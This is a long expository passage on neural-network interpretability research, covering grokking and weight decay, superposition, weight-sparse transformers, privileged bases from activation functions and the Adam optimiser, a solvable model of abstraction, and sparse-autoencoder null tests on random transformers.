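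Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) that makes this idea more precise. In this theory, a network contains both a memorising circuit and a general one, and weight decay favours whichever produces the same outputs with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights to memorise more examples, whereas the general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. The theory correctly predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on a much smaller dataset.

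Useful weight decay also has an upper limit. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, with 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. In its examples, a network memorised its training pairs with a decay of 0.000033, grokked with 0.00012, and lost its accuracy on the training pairs with 0.0012. The learning rates in these three examples also differed, though by less than a factor of three. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes weight decay as a threshold for forming Fourier structure, the pattern of waves in the weights.

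Networks that generalise can differ in how readable they are. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and the networks still grokked at two of the three dropout rates. But the waves were much less distinct in their embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. On an index of how strongly a few frequencies dominate, these networks scored 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks that generalised with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of what it computes.

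### Why the network learns waves

Weight decay affects whether the algorithm develops, but the waves could come from the symmetry of the task. Increasing a by 1 moves the answer one place around the circle, whatever a and b are. Suppose a network represents each number as a vector, and adding 1 always applies the same linear operation to that vector. Repeating this step 113 times must restore the original vector. Any part of the vector that changes must therefore rotate by a multiple of 1/113 of a turn at each step. The coordinates of these rotating parts are the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found.

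This argument supports the supervision account, because the targets determine which variables suit a general solution. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reaches a similar result from the mathematics of training, predicting that a two-layer network learns the frequencies one at a time. It also notes that researchers have found such waves in large language models doing arithmetic. But symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the network without weight decay had the same targets and did not learn the waves. Memorisation also fits the training pairs, so something else must favour the general solution.

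Maximising the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, could supply that preference. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that in networks with the largest margin for a given size of weights, each neuron uses a single frequency and the neurons together use every frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends this to sums of k numbers modulo P, in networks with one hidden layer and at least 2^(2k−1) · (P − 1)/2 neurons. For two numbers modulo 113, that is at least 448 neurons.

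The theory explains why most neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer had one frequency each, but not why the transformer used only five frequencies. It predicts that a network with 512 neurons would use all 56. The mismatch may arise because the transformer's design differs from the one in the proofs, or because training stopped short of the largest margin. Maximising the margin belongs to the compression account here, as it did for next-token prediction.

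### Grokking without weight decay

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding largely explains why networks trained on scarce data without weight decay fail to generalize. The experiments with weight decay therefore may not show that an explicit penalty is necessary. In the 32-bit format that most training uses, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it unchanged. Once the correct answer's score leads the others by about 16, the softmax assigns it a probability of exactly 1. The loss on that example is then zero, and the gradient that would raise the correct answer's score disappears.

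Networks reach this point because, after memorising the training pairs, they can keep lowering the loss by making all their weights larger, which increases the lead of each correct answer's score without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues tested their explanation first by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly and so avoids the rounding errors. A network with two hidden layers then grokked without weight decay, even though its weights grew substantially. Second, they removed the part of each gradient step that only rescales the weights. Networks then generalised without the long delay, in one case reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. In an appendix, they report similarly sparse Fourier structure in networks trained without weight decay.

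Small weights are therefore not necessary for grokking, and weight decay may help mainly by preventing the rescaling. But the result doesn't rule out compression in the broader sense. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof that, in a large class of networks, gradient descent increases the margin relative to the size of the weights even without weight decay. Their changes let this process continue where rounding would have stopped it. They also cite Mallinar and colleagues (2024), who showed that models other than neural networks can grok, which makes it less likely that the explanation lies in how a particular network is built.

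The training procedure still matters. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) keeps the data, architecture and regularisation fixed and multiplies the initial weights by a constant. On modular addition, networks learn steadily when the constant is below about 0.4 and grok when it is above. According to the paper's subtitle, the two kinds of training produce the same features but encode them differently. If so, evidence about which variables a network learns may not show how easily people can read them.

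### Two features in one neuron

Weight decay limits the size of the weights, but a network can also be short of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this shortage with a small network that compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, as h = Wx, then tries to reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature in the data is usually zero, just as most properties are absent from most images or sentences.

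The simplest case has two features and one hidden neuron. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and b is zero. One option is to store the first feature and ignore the second, with W = [1, 0]. The squared error is then 1 whenever the second feature is on, so the expected error is p.

The other option is W = [1, −1], which stores the features with opposite signs. The neuron's activity is the first feature minus the second, and ReLU turns this difference into a reconstruction of each feature.

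| Features | Activity | Reconstruction | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| Only the first on | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Only the second on | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Both on | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | p² |

When one neuron stores both features, errors occur only when both are on, so the expected error is 2p², where p is the probability that each feature is on. At p = 0.1, this is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for storing one feature. At p = 0.5, both options have an expected error of 0.5, so storing both features is better when p is below 0.5. Giving each option its best bias lowers both errors, and storing both features is then better only when p is below about 0.38.

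This is the simplest form of superposition. The neuron responds to two unrelated features, so its activity no longer has a single meaning. A linear probe can still recover much of the information about each feature. At p = 0.1, a probe that reports the first feature whenever the activity exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are on, which happens 1% of the time. A similar probe works for the second feature, whereas a neuron devoted to the first would carry no information about the second.

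Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers also have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, which features can use instead of opposite ones. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions, known as superposition, never worked better than storing only as many as there were dimensions, because nothing could filter out the interference between features. So the effect of having few dimensions also depends on the data and the architecture.

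Superposition does not reduce the abstraction score. Because h = Wx, turning a feature on moves the activity in the same direction whatever the other features are. But the directions overlap, so the representation is less disentangled, and decoding becomes less accurate when many features are on at once. Researchers can look for the directions with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activity vector using a few directions from a large learned set.

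It is uncertain how much superposition obscures the neurons of real language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in certain layers of these models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. They traced causal circuits directly through the neurons. Elhage and colleagues are unsure how far their own toy results apply to larger networks.

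### Transformers with few connections

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to limit connections instead of neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually increasing the proportion of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

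Gao and colleagues measured readability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task well when the activity of everything else was frozen at its average. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

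The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to determine its type. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

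With the total number of weights held constant, models with more zero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less accurately. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions more accurate. This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make the circuits readable. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some neurons were still involved in several unrelated concepts, especially on harder tasks.

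A small circuit may also misrepresent how the whole model works. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an essay from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's computations. This could happen, for example, if the search, which rewards small circuits that perform well, finds a way of getting the answer that the full model hardly uses. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, but they agree that freezing activity at its average is an imperfect test.

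In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a different test that doesn't require choosing tasks in advance. They deleted single nonzero weights and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, for example "after a quotation mark". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. To count as robust, a rule also had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

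| Model | Rules that passed on the original text | Rules that passed robustly on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and differ in whether training forced weights to zero. Robust rules were about six times as common in the sparse model as in the dense one, but about 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights had no robust rule. The dense models' results on the original text show how easily a language model can write a plausible rule that fails on other text.

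### Why the kind of compression matters

Penalising large weights (weight decay) and limiting connections have different effects partly because rotating a layer can change the number of connections but not the sum of squared weights. Suppose two neurons each read one variable, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the layer by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The sum of squared weights stays at 2, so weight decay doesn't favour either version. But the number of nonzero weights rises from two to four, so a limit on connections favours the original version, in which each neuron has one meaning. Weight decay can produce neurons with one meaning only if something else, such as the nonlinearity, makes the neurons' axes different from other directions.

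A shortage of neurons and a penalty on weights can have opposite effects on how much features overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varied weight decay in a toy network similar to that of Elhage and colleagues. With weak decay, the network represented nearly all the features in overlapping directions, but with strong decay it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. Stronger decay reduced the overlap because the network left features out, so the remaining features were easier to separate but fewer could be decoded.

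Limiting connections does not always help either. Nanda and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and tends to push small weights to zero. None of the networks trained with it grokked. In a network that takes the two numbers directly as input, a neuron that responds to one memorised pair needs only two input connections, one for each number, while a neuron that follows a wave needs a connection to nearly every possible number. Sparse connections may therefore favour memorising on this task, as Nanda and colleagues suspected, though they tried only three strengths of the penalty.

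The effect of compression on readability therefore depends on which resource is scarce. Weight decay can help a network find general variables that a linear probe can decode and the network uses, as in modular addition, but it does not by itself align those variables with neurons. A shortage of neurons makes single neurons harder to read, though the features' directions can remain recoverable and abstract if few features are active at once. Limiting connections has made neurons and circuits easier to read in small language models, but it required much more computation and may hinder variables that need many connections.

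## Theory and experiments on architecture

According to the architecture explanation, the activation function can align variables with neurons because it makes the neurons' axes different from other directions. Weight decay alone can't do this. In the same explanation, the activation function and the number of layers also affect abstraction, which doesn't depend on the neurons' axes.

### How an activation function singles out directions

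A function f favours no direction if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way, so f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every rotation R. Multiplying a vector by a constant has this property, but ReLU does not. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (0, 2). ReLU leaves them unchanged, since neither number is negative. If we first rotate the vector anticlockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (−1.41, 1.41), and ReLU turns it into (0, 1.41). Rotating back gives (1, 1) instead of (0, 2).

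In a linear network, the next layer's weights could cancel the rotation. They can't here, because the same three steps also turn the input (1, 1) into (1, 1), so both inputs produce the same output in every later layer. The rotated network therefore computes a different function, and one orientation can have a lower loss than another. Only a few changes leave the function intact, such as swapping two neurons or, with tanh, reversing a neuron's sign.

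Ordinary activation functions act on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes form a privileged basis, a set of directions unlike the others. But the symmetry argument doesn't show that training will place activity along those axes, or that a person would recognise the variables represented there, so both need to be tested by experiment.

### Moving the axes

If the activation function makes the neurons' axes special, then moving its privileged basis should move the representation too. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on autoencoders for handwritten digits and small photographs. Ordinary tanh squashes a vector along each neuron's axis. Bird chose other unit vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, and squashed along those instead. When they are perpendicular, the function is

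f(x) = tanh(x · b₁) b₁ + tanh(x · b₂) b₂ + …

With two neurons, b₁ could be (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ (−0.71, 0.71). The function then acts on the two diagonals as ordinary tanh acts on the axes.

Bird tried to rule out other sources of preferred directions by using gradient descent with momentum, random initial weights with no preferred direction, and no weight penalty or normalisation. In the main network, no activation function came before the layer under study, so activation functions could influence that layer's activity only by changing how training adjusted the weights.

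Bird measured where the activity lay by rotating a direction through the plane of each pair of chosen vectors and counting the images whose activity was within about 26 degrees of it. After training, the count peaked when the direction lined up with a chosen vector, and some peaks included around 90% of the images. Before training, the count was low at every angle. In a trained network, the same procedure gave almost no signal when Bird replaced the chosen vectors with the neurons' own axes or random directions.

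The activation function determined which directions were special, but not whether activity would lie along the chosen vectors. When Bird used sets with one more vector than there were neurons, spread evenly through the space, activity gathered between the vectors in small networks and along them in larger ones. Sets with many more vectors than neurons gave both results. Bird suggests that positions between the vectors offer more capacity. For example, ten perpendicular axes have 20 ends, but 1,024 diagonals lie between them.

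There is less evidence that the privileged directions carry readable variables. In one network trained on photographs, activity along a privileged direction was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and most other categories. Bird interprets the direction as a detector for sky and water. But Bird picked it by hand and judged its meaning by eye, and some other directions showed no similar pattern.

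A second study, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removed the privileged basis instead of moving it. The replacement for tanh was

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖

This function shortens a vector by an amount that depends only on its length. It equals ordinary tanh along every neuron's axis and differs elsewhere. For the input (1, 1), ordinary tanh gives (0.76, 0.76) and this function gives (0.63, 0.63).

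Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on the same photographs. With ordinary tanh, activity in the 18-neuron layer gathered into narrow beams during training, mostly along the axes or diagonally between them. With the replacement function, it stayed spread out and didn't align with any axis. The same contrast appeared with a leaky version of ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Leaky ReLU has no upper or lower limit, so the flat ends of tanh can't be the whole cause. In deeper autoencoders, activity sometimes formed clusters without a privileged basis, but in directions unrelated to the neurons. Clusters can therefore come from the data or the task, but the activation function aligned them with neurons.

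The evidence consists mainly of plots that Bird compared by eye. Each plot combines many planes through pairs of axes, which Bird warns can produce a faint false alignment. The number of points in the plots is also hard to interpret. It rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training with ordinary tanh, which Bird takes to mean that the great majority of images align with the beams. But an image whose activity lies along one axis is counted once in each of the 17 planes that contain that axis, so 200,000 points could come from as few as 12,000 of the 50,000 training images. Even so, the count stayed near 2,000 without a privileged basis. Preliminary results also linked the beams to less accurate reconstruction, so a structure that makes neurons easier to inspect may not improve the network's performance.

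### Agreement between separately trained networks

If the neurons' axes matter, networks that start from different random weights might also develop similar individual neurons. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) compared two hypotheses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, two networks may learn the same geometry, but one network's representation is a random rotation of the other's. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, their individual neurons also tend to match.

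Measures of similarity that ignore rotation can't distinguish these hypotheses, so Khosla and Williams paired the neurons of two networks to give the highest average correlation. Suppose networks A and B each have one neuron for shape and one for colour, but in opposite orders. If shape and colour are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best pairing has an average correlation of 1. If we rotate B's activity by 45 degrees, each of its neurons responds to both variables, and the best average falls to 0.71. For networks of different sizes, their measure can match one neuron partly to each of several neurons in the other network.

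In image classifiers, the matched correlation fell steadily as one network's activity was rotated towards a random orientation, in both early and late layers. This happened between two copies of the same architecture with different initial weights, between two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and between networks trained on different image collections. The neurons' own axes therefore agreed better than random ones did, although the neurons were far from identical.

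Khosla and Williams suggest that ReLU may break the symmetry between directions, but they did not test this by changing the activation function. The optimiser could also contribute. Neurons that match across networks aren't necessarily readable. Some in first layers are recognisable edge detectors, but Khosla and Williams note that researchers can't identify a meaning for most hidden neurons.

### Preferred directions from the optimiser

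The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to through weight matrices. If we rotate this vector and adjust all the matrices to match, the model computes the same function, so no direction in the residual stream should be special. Yet researchers have found that a few of its coordinates in large language models take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate.

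Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They measured this imbalance by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. Normally distributed numbers have a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate is 20 and the other 1,279 are split about evenly between 1 and −1, the kurtosis is about 73. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but a random rotation brought it to almost exactly 3 by spreading the large values over many coordinates.

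One possible cause of the extreme values was layer normalisation, which rescales the vector and, to a small extent, treats its coordinates separately. Replacing it with a version that does not depend on the choice of axes did not remove the extreme values. Another possible cause was rounding error, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the model did not rely on having large values in separate coordinates.

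Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When each read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so good performance did not require the extreme values. They seemed to arise when many layers shared one set of axes during training.

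The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that most language models use. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of that weight's step. This makes its path depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and would move in the same direction if we rotated the coordinates. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so its direction is 45 degrees from the first axis instead of 18. If we rotated the coordinates so that the gradient lay along one axis, Adam would move along the gradient.

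Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested it directly by training the same 12-million-weight language model twice on simple stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3. With gradient descent and momentum, it stayed close to the normal value throughout, but training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam's method but computed its running averages in a rotated basis, which nearly eliminated the extreme values. This is stronger evidence about the cause because it changes the axes while keeping the adaptive steps.

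The optimiser can affect how well a model learns a task, as well as how its coordinates look. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares nine optimisers on a sensing task, where a model must recover a hidden structure from limited measurements. Four of them, including plain gradient descent, should behave the same after a rotation of the coordinates, and five, including Adam, should not. Each of the first four brought the error below 0.3 at some learning rate, but none of the other five did at any rate tested.

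These studies show that Adam can create a privileged basis, but not that it makes single coordinates readable. *S2D* (2026) reviews the evidence and treats the extreme sizes as mostly a by-product of optimisation, but the main directions of the weights as meaningful. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the extreme coordinates, but give no results. Adam also can't explain the alignment in Bird's autoencoders, which were trained using gradient descent with momentum. The activation function was enough to produce the alignment in those models.

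### A solvable model of abstraction

Rotating a layer does not change its abstraction score, so a privileged basis can't explain abstraction by itself. Yang and colleagues derive the score from the inputs, the targets and the number of layers. Their simplest network has one hidden layer and no activation function, and learns about objects that vary in shape and colour.

As before, the score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖I‖²/‖S‖² compares the interaction part of the average activity with the shape part. Yang and colleagues treat the interaction part as noise and the shape part as signal, so ν is a noise-to-signal ratio, although the interaction part is a fixed pattern, not random. We can calculate the same ratio for the inputs, νx, and for the targets, νy.

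To solve the training process exactly, Yang and colleagues assume that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer, with a small penalty on their size. They also assume that the parts for shape, colour, interaction and the overall average are orthogonal. Each part then grows independently. Let q be the strength of one part in the hidden layer, proportional to its squared length, and let x and y be its strengths in the inputs and the targets. Then

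dq/dt = 2γqxy / (1 + γq)²

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty. While q is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. Once q is large, the right-hand side is close to 2xy/(γq), and the solution approaches q = 2√(xyt/γ). At any given late time, the strength of each part is therefore proportional to √(xy). Dividing the strength of the interaction part by that of the shape part gives a final ratio of √(νx·νy), so the final abstraction score is

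(1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

The table works out three cases.

| νx (inputs) | νy (targets) | Score of the inputs | Score of the targets | Final score of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

In the first case, the four combinations could be equally far apart in the input, with no common shape direction, while the targets are separate labels for shape and colour. The product of the two ratios is zero, so the perfect score comes from the targets alone. The third case could arise if the network also had to output the interaction at half the strength of the other labels. The interaction part of the targets would then have a quarter of the squared length of the shape part, and the final score would drop to 0.33.

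The first case agrees with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, whose targets were also the variables themselves. Their proof relied on penalties on both layers, whereas here the penalty applies only to the output weights. The new law also covers targets that are not abstract. Next-token prediction may be an example, because the next word is partly random and Yang and colleagues expect its νy to be well above zero.

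### Depth and initial scale

Adding hidden layers changes how much the inputs and the targets each contribute. With L hidden layers, and assuming that every layer amplifies a given part equally, the noise-to-signal ratio in the last hidden layer approaches

νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1))

With one hidden layer, the inputs and targets have equal exponents of ½, as before. With three, the exponents are ¼ for the inputs and ¾ for the targets. In the third case of the table, where the targets are more abstract than the inputs, the final score rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.48 with three and 0.55 with nine, approaching the targets' score of 0.6. If we swap the two ratios so that the inputs are more abstract, the score falls from 0.33 to 0.17 and then 0.07. Depth therefore makes the hidden geometry more like that of the targets, and improves abstraction only when the targets are more abstract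 than the inputs. Within one deep network, the score moves gradually from the inputs' score towards the last hidden layer's.

The scale of the initial weights doesn't affect the final score, but it can greatly affect the score during training. In the second case in the table, the final score is 0.6. Early in training, the interaction part grows exponentially at 0.25 × 0.25, or one-sixteenth, of the shape part's rate. If both start with γq = 0.0001, the shape part becomes large while the interaction part is still tiny, and the score exceeds 0.999 before it falls. If both start with γq = 1, there is almost no exponential phase and the score peaks at about 0.67. The time spent near a perfect score grows with the logarithm of one over the initial scale. A network that starts with very small weights can therefore look almost perfectly abstract until training stops, even if its score would eventually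 be low.

Yang and colleagues found qualitative agreement with these predictions in small convolutional networks trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with floor colour, wall colour, size and orientation varying at random. Across 20 repetitions, networks with larger initial weights had a lower maximum score, and deeper networks had a higher final score. In an eight-layer network, later layers were more abstract than earlier ones. These networks had activation functions and did not meet the model's other assumptions, which suggests that the effects of depth and initial weight size do not depend on the model's exact assumptions.

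### How nonlinear functions weaken abstraction

An activation function can reduce abstraction as soon as a layer applies it. Suppose a neuron responds equally to shape and colour, so that its input is 2 for a red square, 0 for a red circle, 0 for a blue square and −2 for a blue circle. The difference between square and circle is 2 for both colours. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the difference disappears for blue items but remains 2 for red ones. A neuron that responds to shape alone might have inputs of 1 for squares and −1 for circles. After ReLU, the difference is 1 for both colours.

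Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for very wide layers whose neurons combine the variables with random, normally distributed weights. If the score is positive before the activation function, then ReLU, leaky ReLU and the S-shaped error function (erf) cannot increase it. By their formula, ReLU reduces a perfect score to about 0.47 when shape and colour are equally strong, the overall average is zero and items with the same shape and colour are identical.

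This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result that optimal ReLU layers are perfectly abstract after the activation function, because the neurons in the two settings differ. Wang and colleagues' optimal layer for squares and circles in red and blue had separate neurons for shape and colour, and ReLU does not reduce the abstraction of such neurons. In the setting that Yang and colleagues analyse, most neurons mix the variables. Having separate neurons for each variable, called axis alignment, is a different property from abstraction, but it can preserve abstraction when ReLU is applied.

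The activation function also changes what a network learns. With erf, the final pre-activation score stays close to the linear law, especially when activity stays within the central part of the curve. With ReLU, using separate shape and colour labels as targets no longer guarantees abstraction. If shape and colour are equally strong, the final score is 1 only when νx is at most 1, meaning that the inputs' own score is at least 0. At νx = 2.7, where the inputs' score is −0.46, the final score is 0.2 in a ReLU network and 1 in a linear one. As νx grows indefinitely, the ReLU network's score approaches −1, where the shape direction among red items is opposite to the one among blue items. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.5 raises the limit on νx for a final score of 1 from 1 to 9.

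Yang and colleagues tested the immediate effect of the activation function in two large trained transformers, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Both use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The researchers replaced GELU with a function that returns its input unchanged, but only in the block just before the activity they measured, and without retraining the models. In DINOv3, the abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer.

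In Gemma 4, they examined 18 concepts, each corresponding to a pair of languages such as English and Spanish, using 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre" per concept. The score rose for all 18 in the model's final residual stream. Linear probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average accuracy gain of about one percentage point. The consistent direction of the change supports the theory, although the proof does not cover GELU or layers of finite width. The small gain in accuracy suggests that the effect matters little for these probes. Neither model was retrained, so the test does not show how GELU affected what the models learned during training.

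### Tanh and ReLU during training

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, had already compared activation functions during training. They used networks with one hidden layer and inputs from four randomly placed clusters, two for each of two labels. They trained only the weights into the hidden layer and fixed the output weights at 1 or −1, though they report that this choice did not affect the main results.

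Both kinds of network learned the labels. In tanh networks, the hidden layer came to resemble the targets and scored high on abstraction and on decoders tested on new conditions. In ReLU networks, the hidden layer kept more of the geometry of the inputs. Alleman and colleagues also tested whether linear decoders could divide the four clusters into two pairs in ways the networks had not learned. Accuracy on these divisions rose during training in ReLU networks and fell in tanh networks.

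The cause lies in how gradient descent changes a neuron's input weights w:

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ

Here εᵢ combines the output error on input i with the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current input. Suppose a neuron's input is 1 for one cluster and −0.5 for another with the same label, and reducing the error requires it to respond more to both. The slope of ReLU is 1 for the first cluster and 0 for the second, so the neuron learns only from the first and becomes more specialised. The slope of tanh is 0.42 for the first and 0.79 for the second. If the clusters' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the response to the second cluster grows faster and the gap between them narrows. Over training, these differences make tanh neurons respond to the label and ReLU neurons to particular clusters.

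Alleman and colleagues then varied how easily a flat boundary could separate the two labels in the input. When the labels followed the exclusive-or of two input variables, neither tanh nor ReLU networks became abstract. Once the labels were even slightly separable, tanh networks largely discarded the geometry of the inputs, while ReLU networks changed gradually and always kept clear traces of it. However, when the researchers added enough noise to the training inputs, tanh networks switched sharply to preserving the inputs' geometry. The switch required more noise when the labels were easier to separate.

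Yang and colleagues' theory gives the same contrast between ReLU and S-shaped functions, even though it assumes very wide layers and output weights that are always optimal. The two studies make different simplifying assumptions, so their agreement makes it less likely that either set produced the result. Neither function is better for readability in every sense. A tanh network may give the trained variable a consistent direction but discard other variables that a researcher would like to find, while a ReLU network may keep those variables decodable but with directions that vary more between contexts.

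For abstraction, architecture determines how much the inputs and the targets each influence the result, but it does not supply the variables. In the linear model, if neither the inputs nor the targets have a consistent shape direction, so that νx and νy are both 1, the final score is 0 at any depth. Axis alignment differs because the activity in Bird's autoencoders followed directions that came from the activation function and had no special status in the images.

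## Untrained networks and other null tests

The compression and supervision accounts both depend on training, because weight penalties and targets have no effect until gradient descent adjusts the weights. A network with random weights is therefore a baseline for both. If researchers can read a variable as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one, training can't explain that result. Alain and Bengio's probes of an untrained digit network are an early example of this test.

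Comparing trained and untrained networks is less useful for testing the architecture account. Both have the same layers and activation functions, but some effects of these components appear only during training. In Bird's autoencoders, activity lined up with the activation function's axes after training but not before. A low score for an untrained network therefore doesn't rule out architecture as a cause.

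Researchers run similar null tests by scrambling the labels, shuffling the inputs or disabling part of the measuring tool. Each test removes one possible source of a high score.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Much of the evidence for readable variables in language models comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activity. Its encoder turns an activity vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions:

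x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

For a layer of 2,304 neurons, the list might have 73,728 entries, of which about 160 are active for a given word. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature. They hope these directions match the ones the network stores in superposition, so that a person can name each one.

There are too many features to inspect by hand, so a language model usually writes a short explanation of each one, based on the passages where the feature is most active. To score the explanation, a language model is given passages with some words marked and uses only the explanation to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

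Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with four variants:

- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
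- the model's own random weights from before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that a word has a different vector each time it occurs

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the noise variant scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of trained and random networks about equally well. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. This agrees with an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

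The features themselves were different. One feature from a randomised model was active for "Stark" in the town name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the name Tony Stark. Such a feature is easy to describe, but it only detects text already in the input. Heap and colleagues measured this using the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight.

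In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy was high, however, in the noise variant, where the features had no consistent meaning, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learned structure. The two measures are more informative together, because only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

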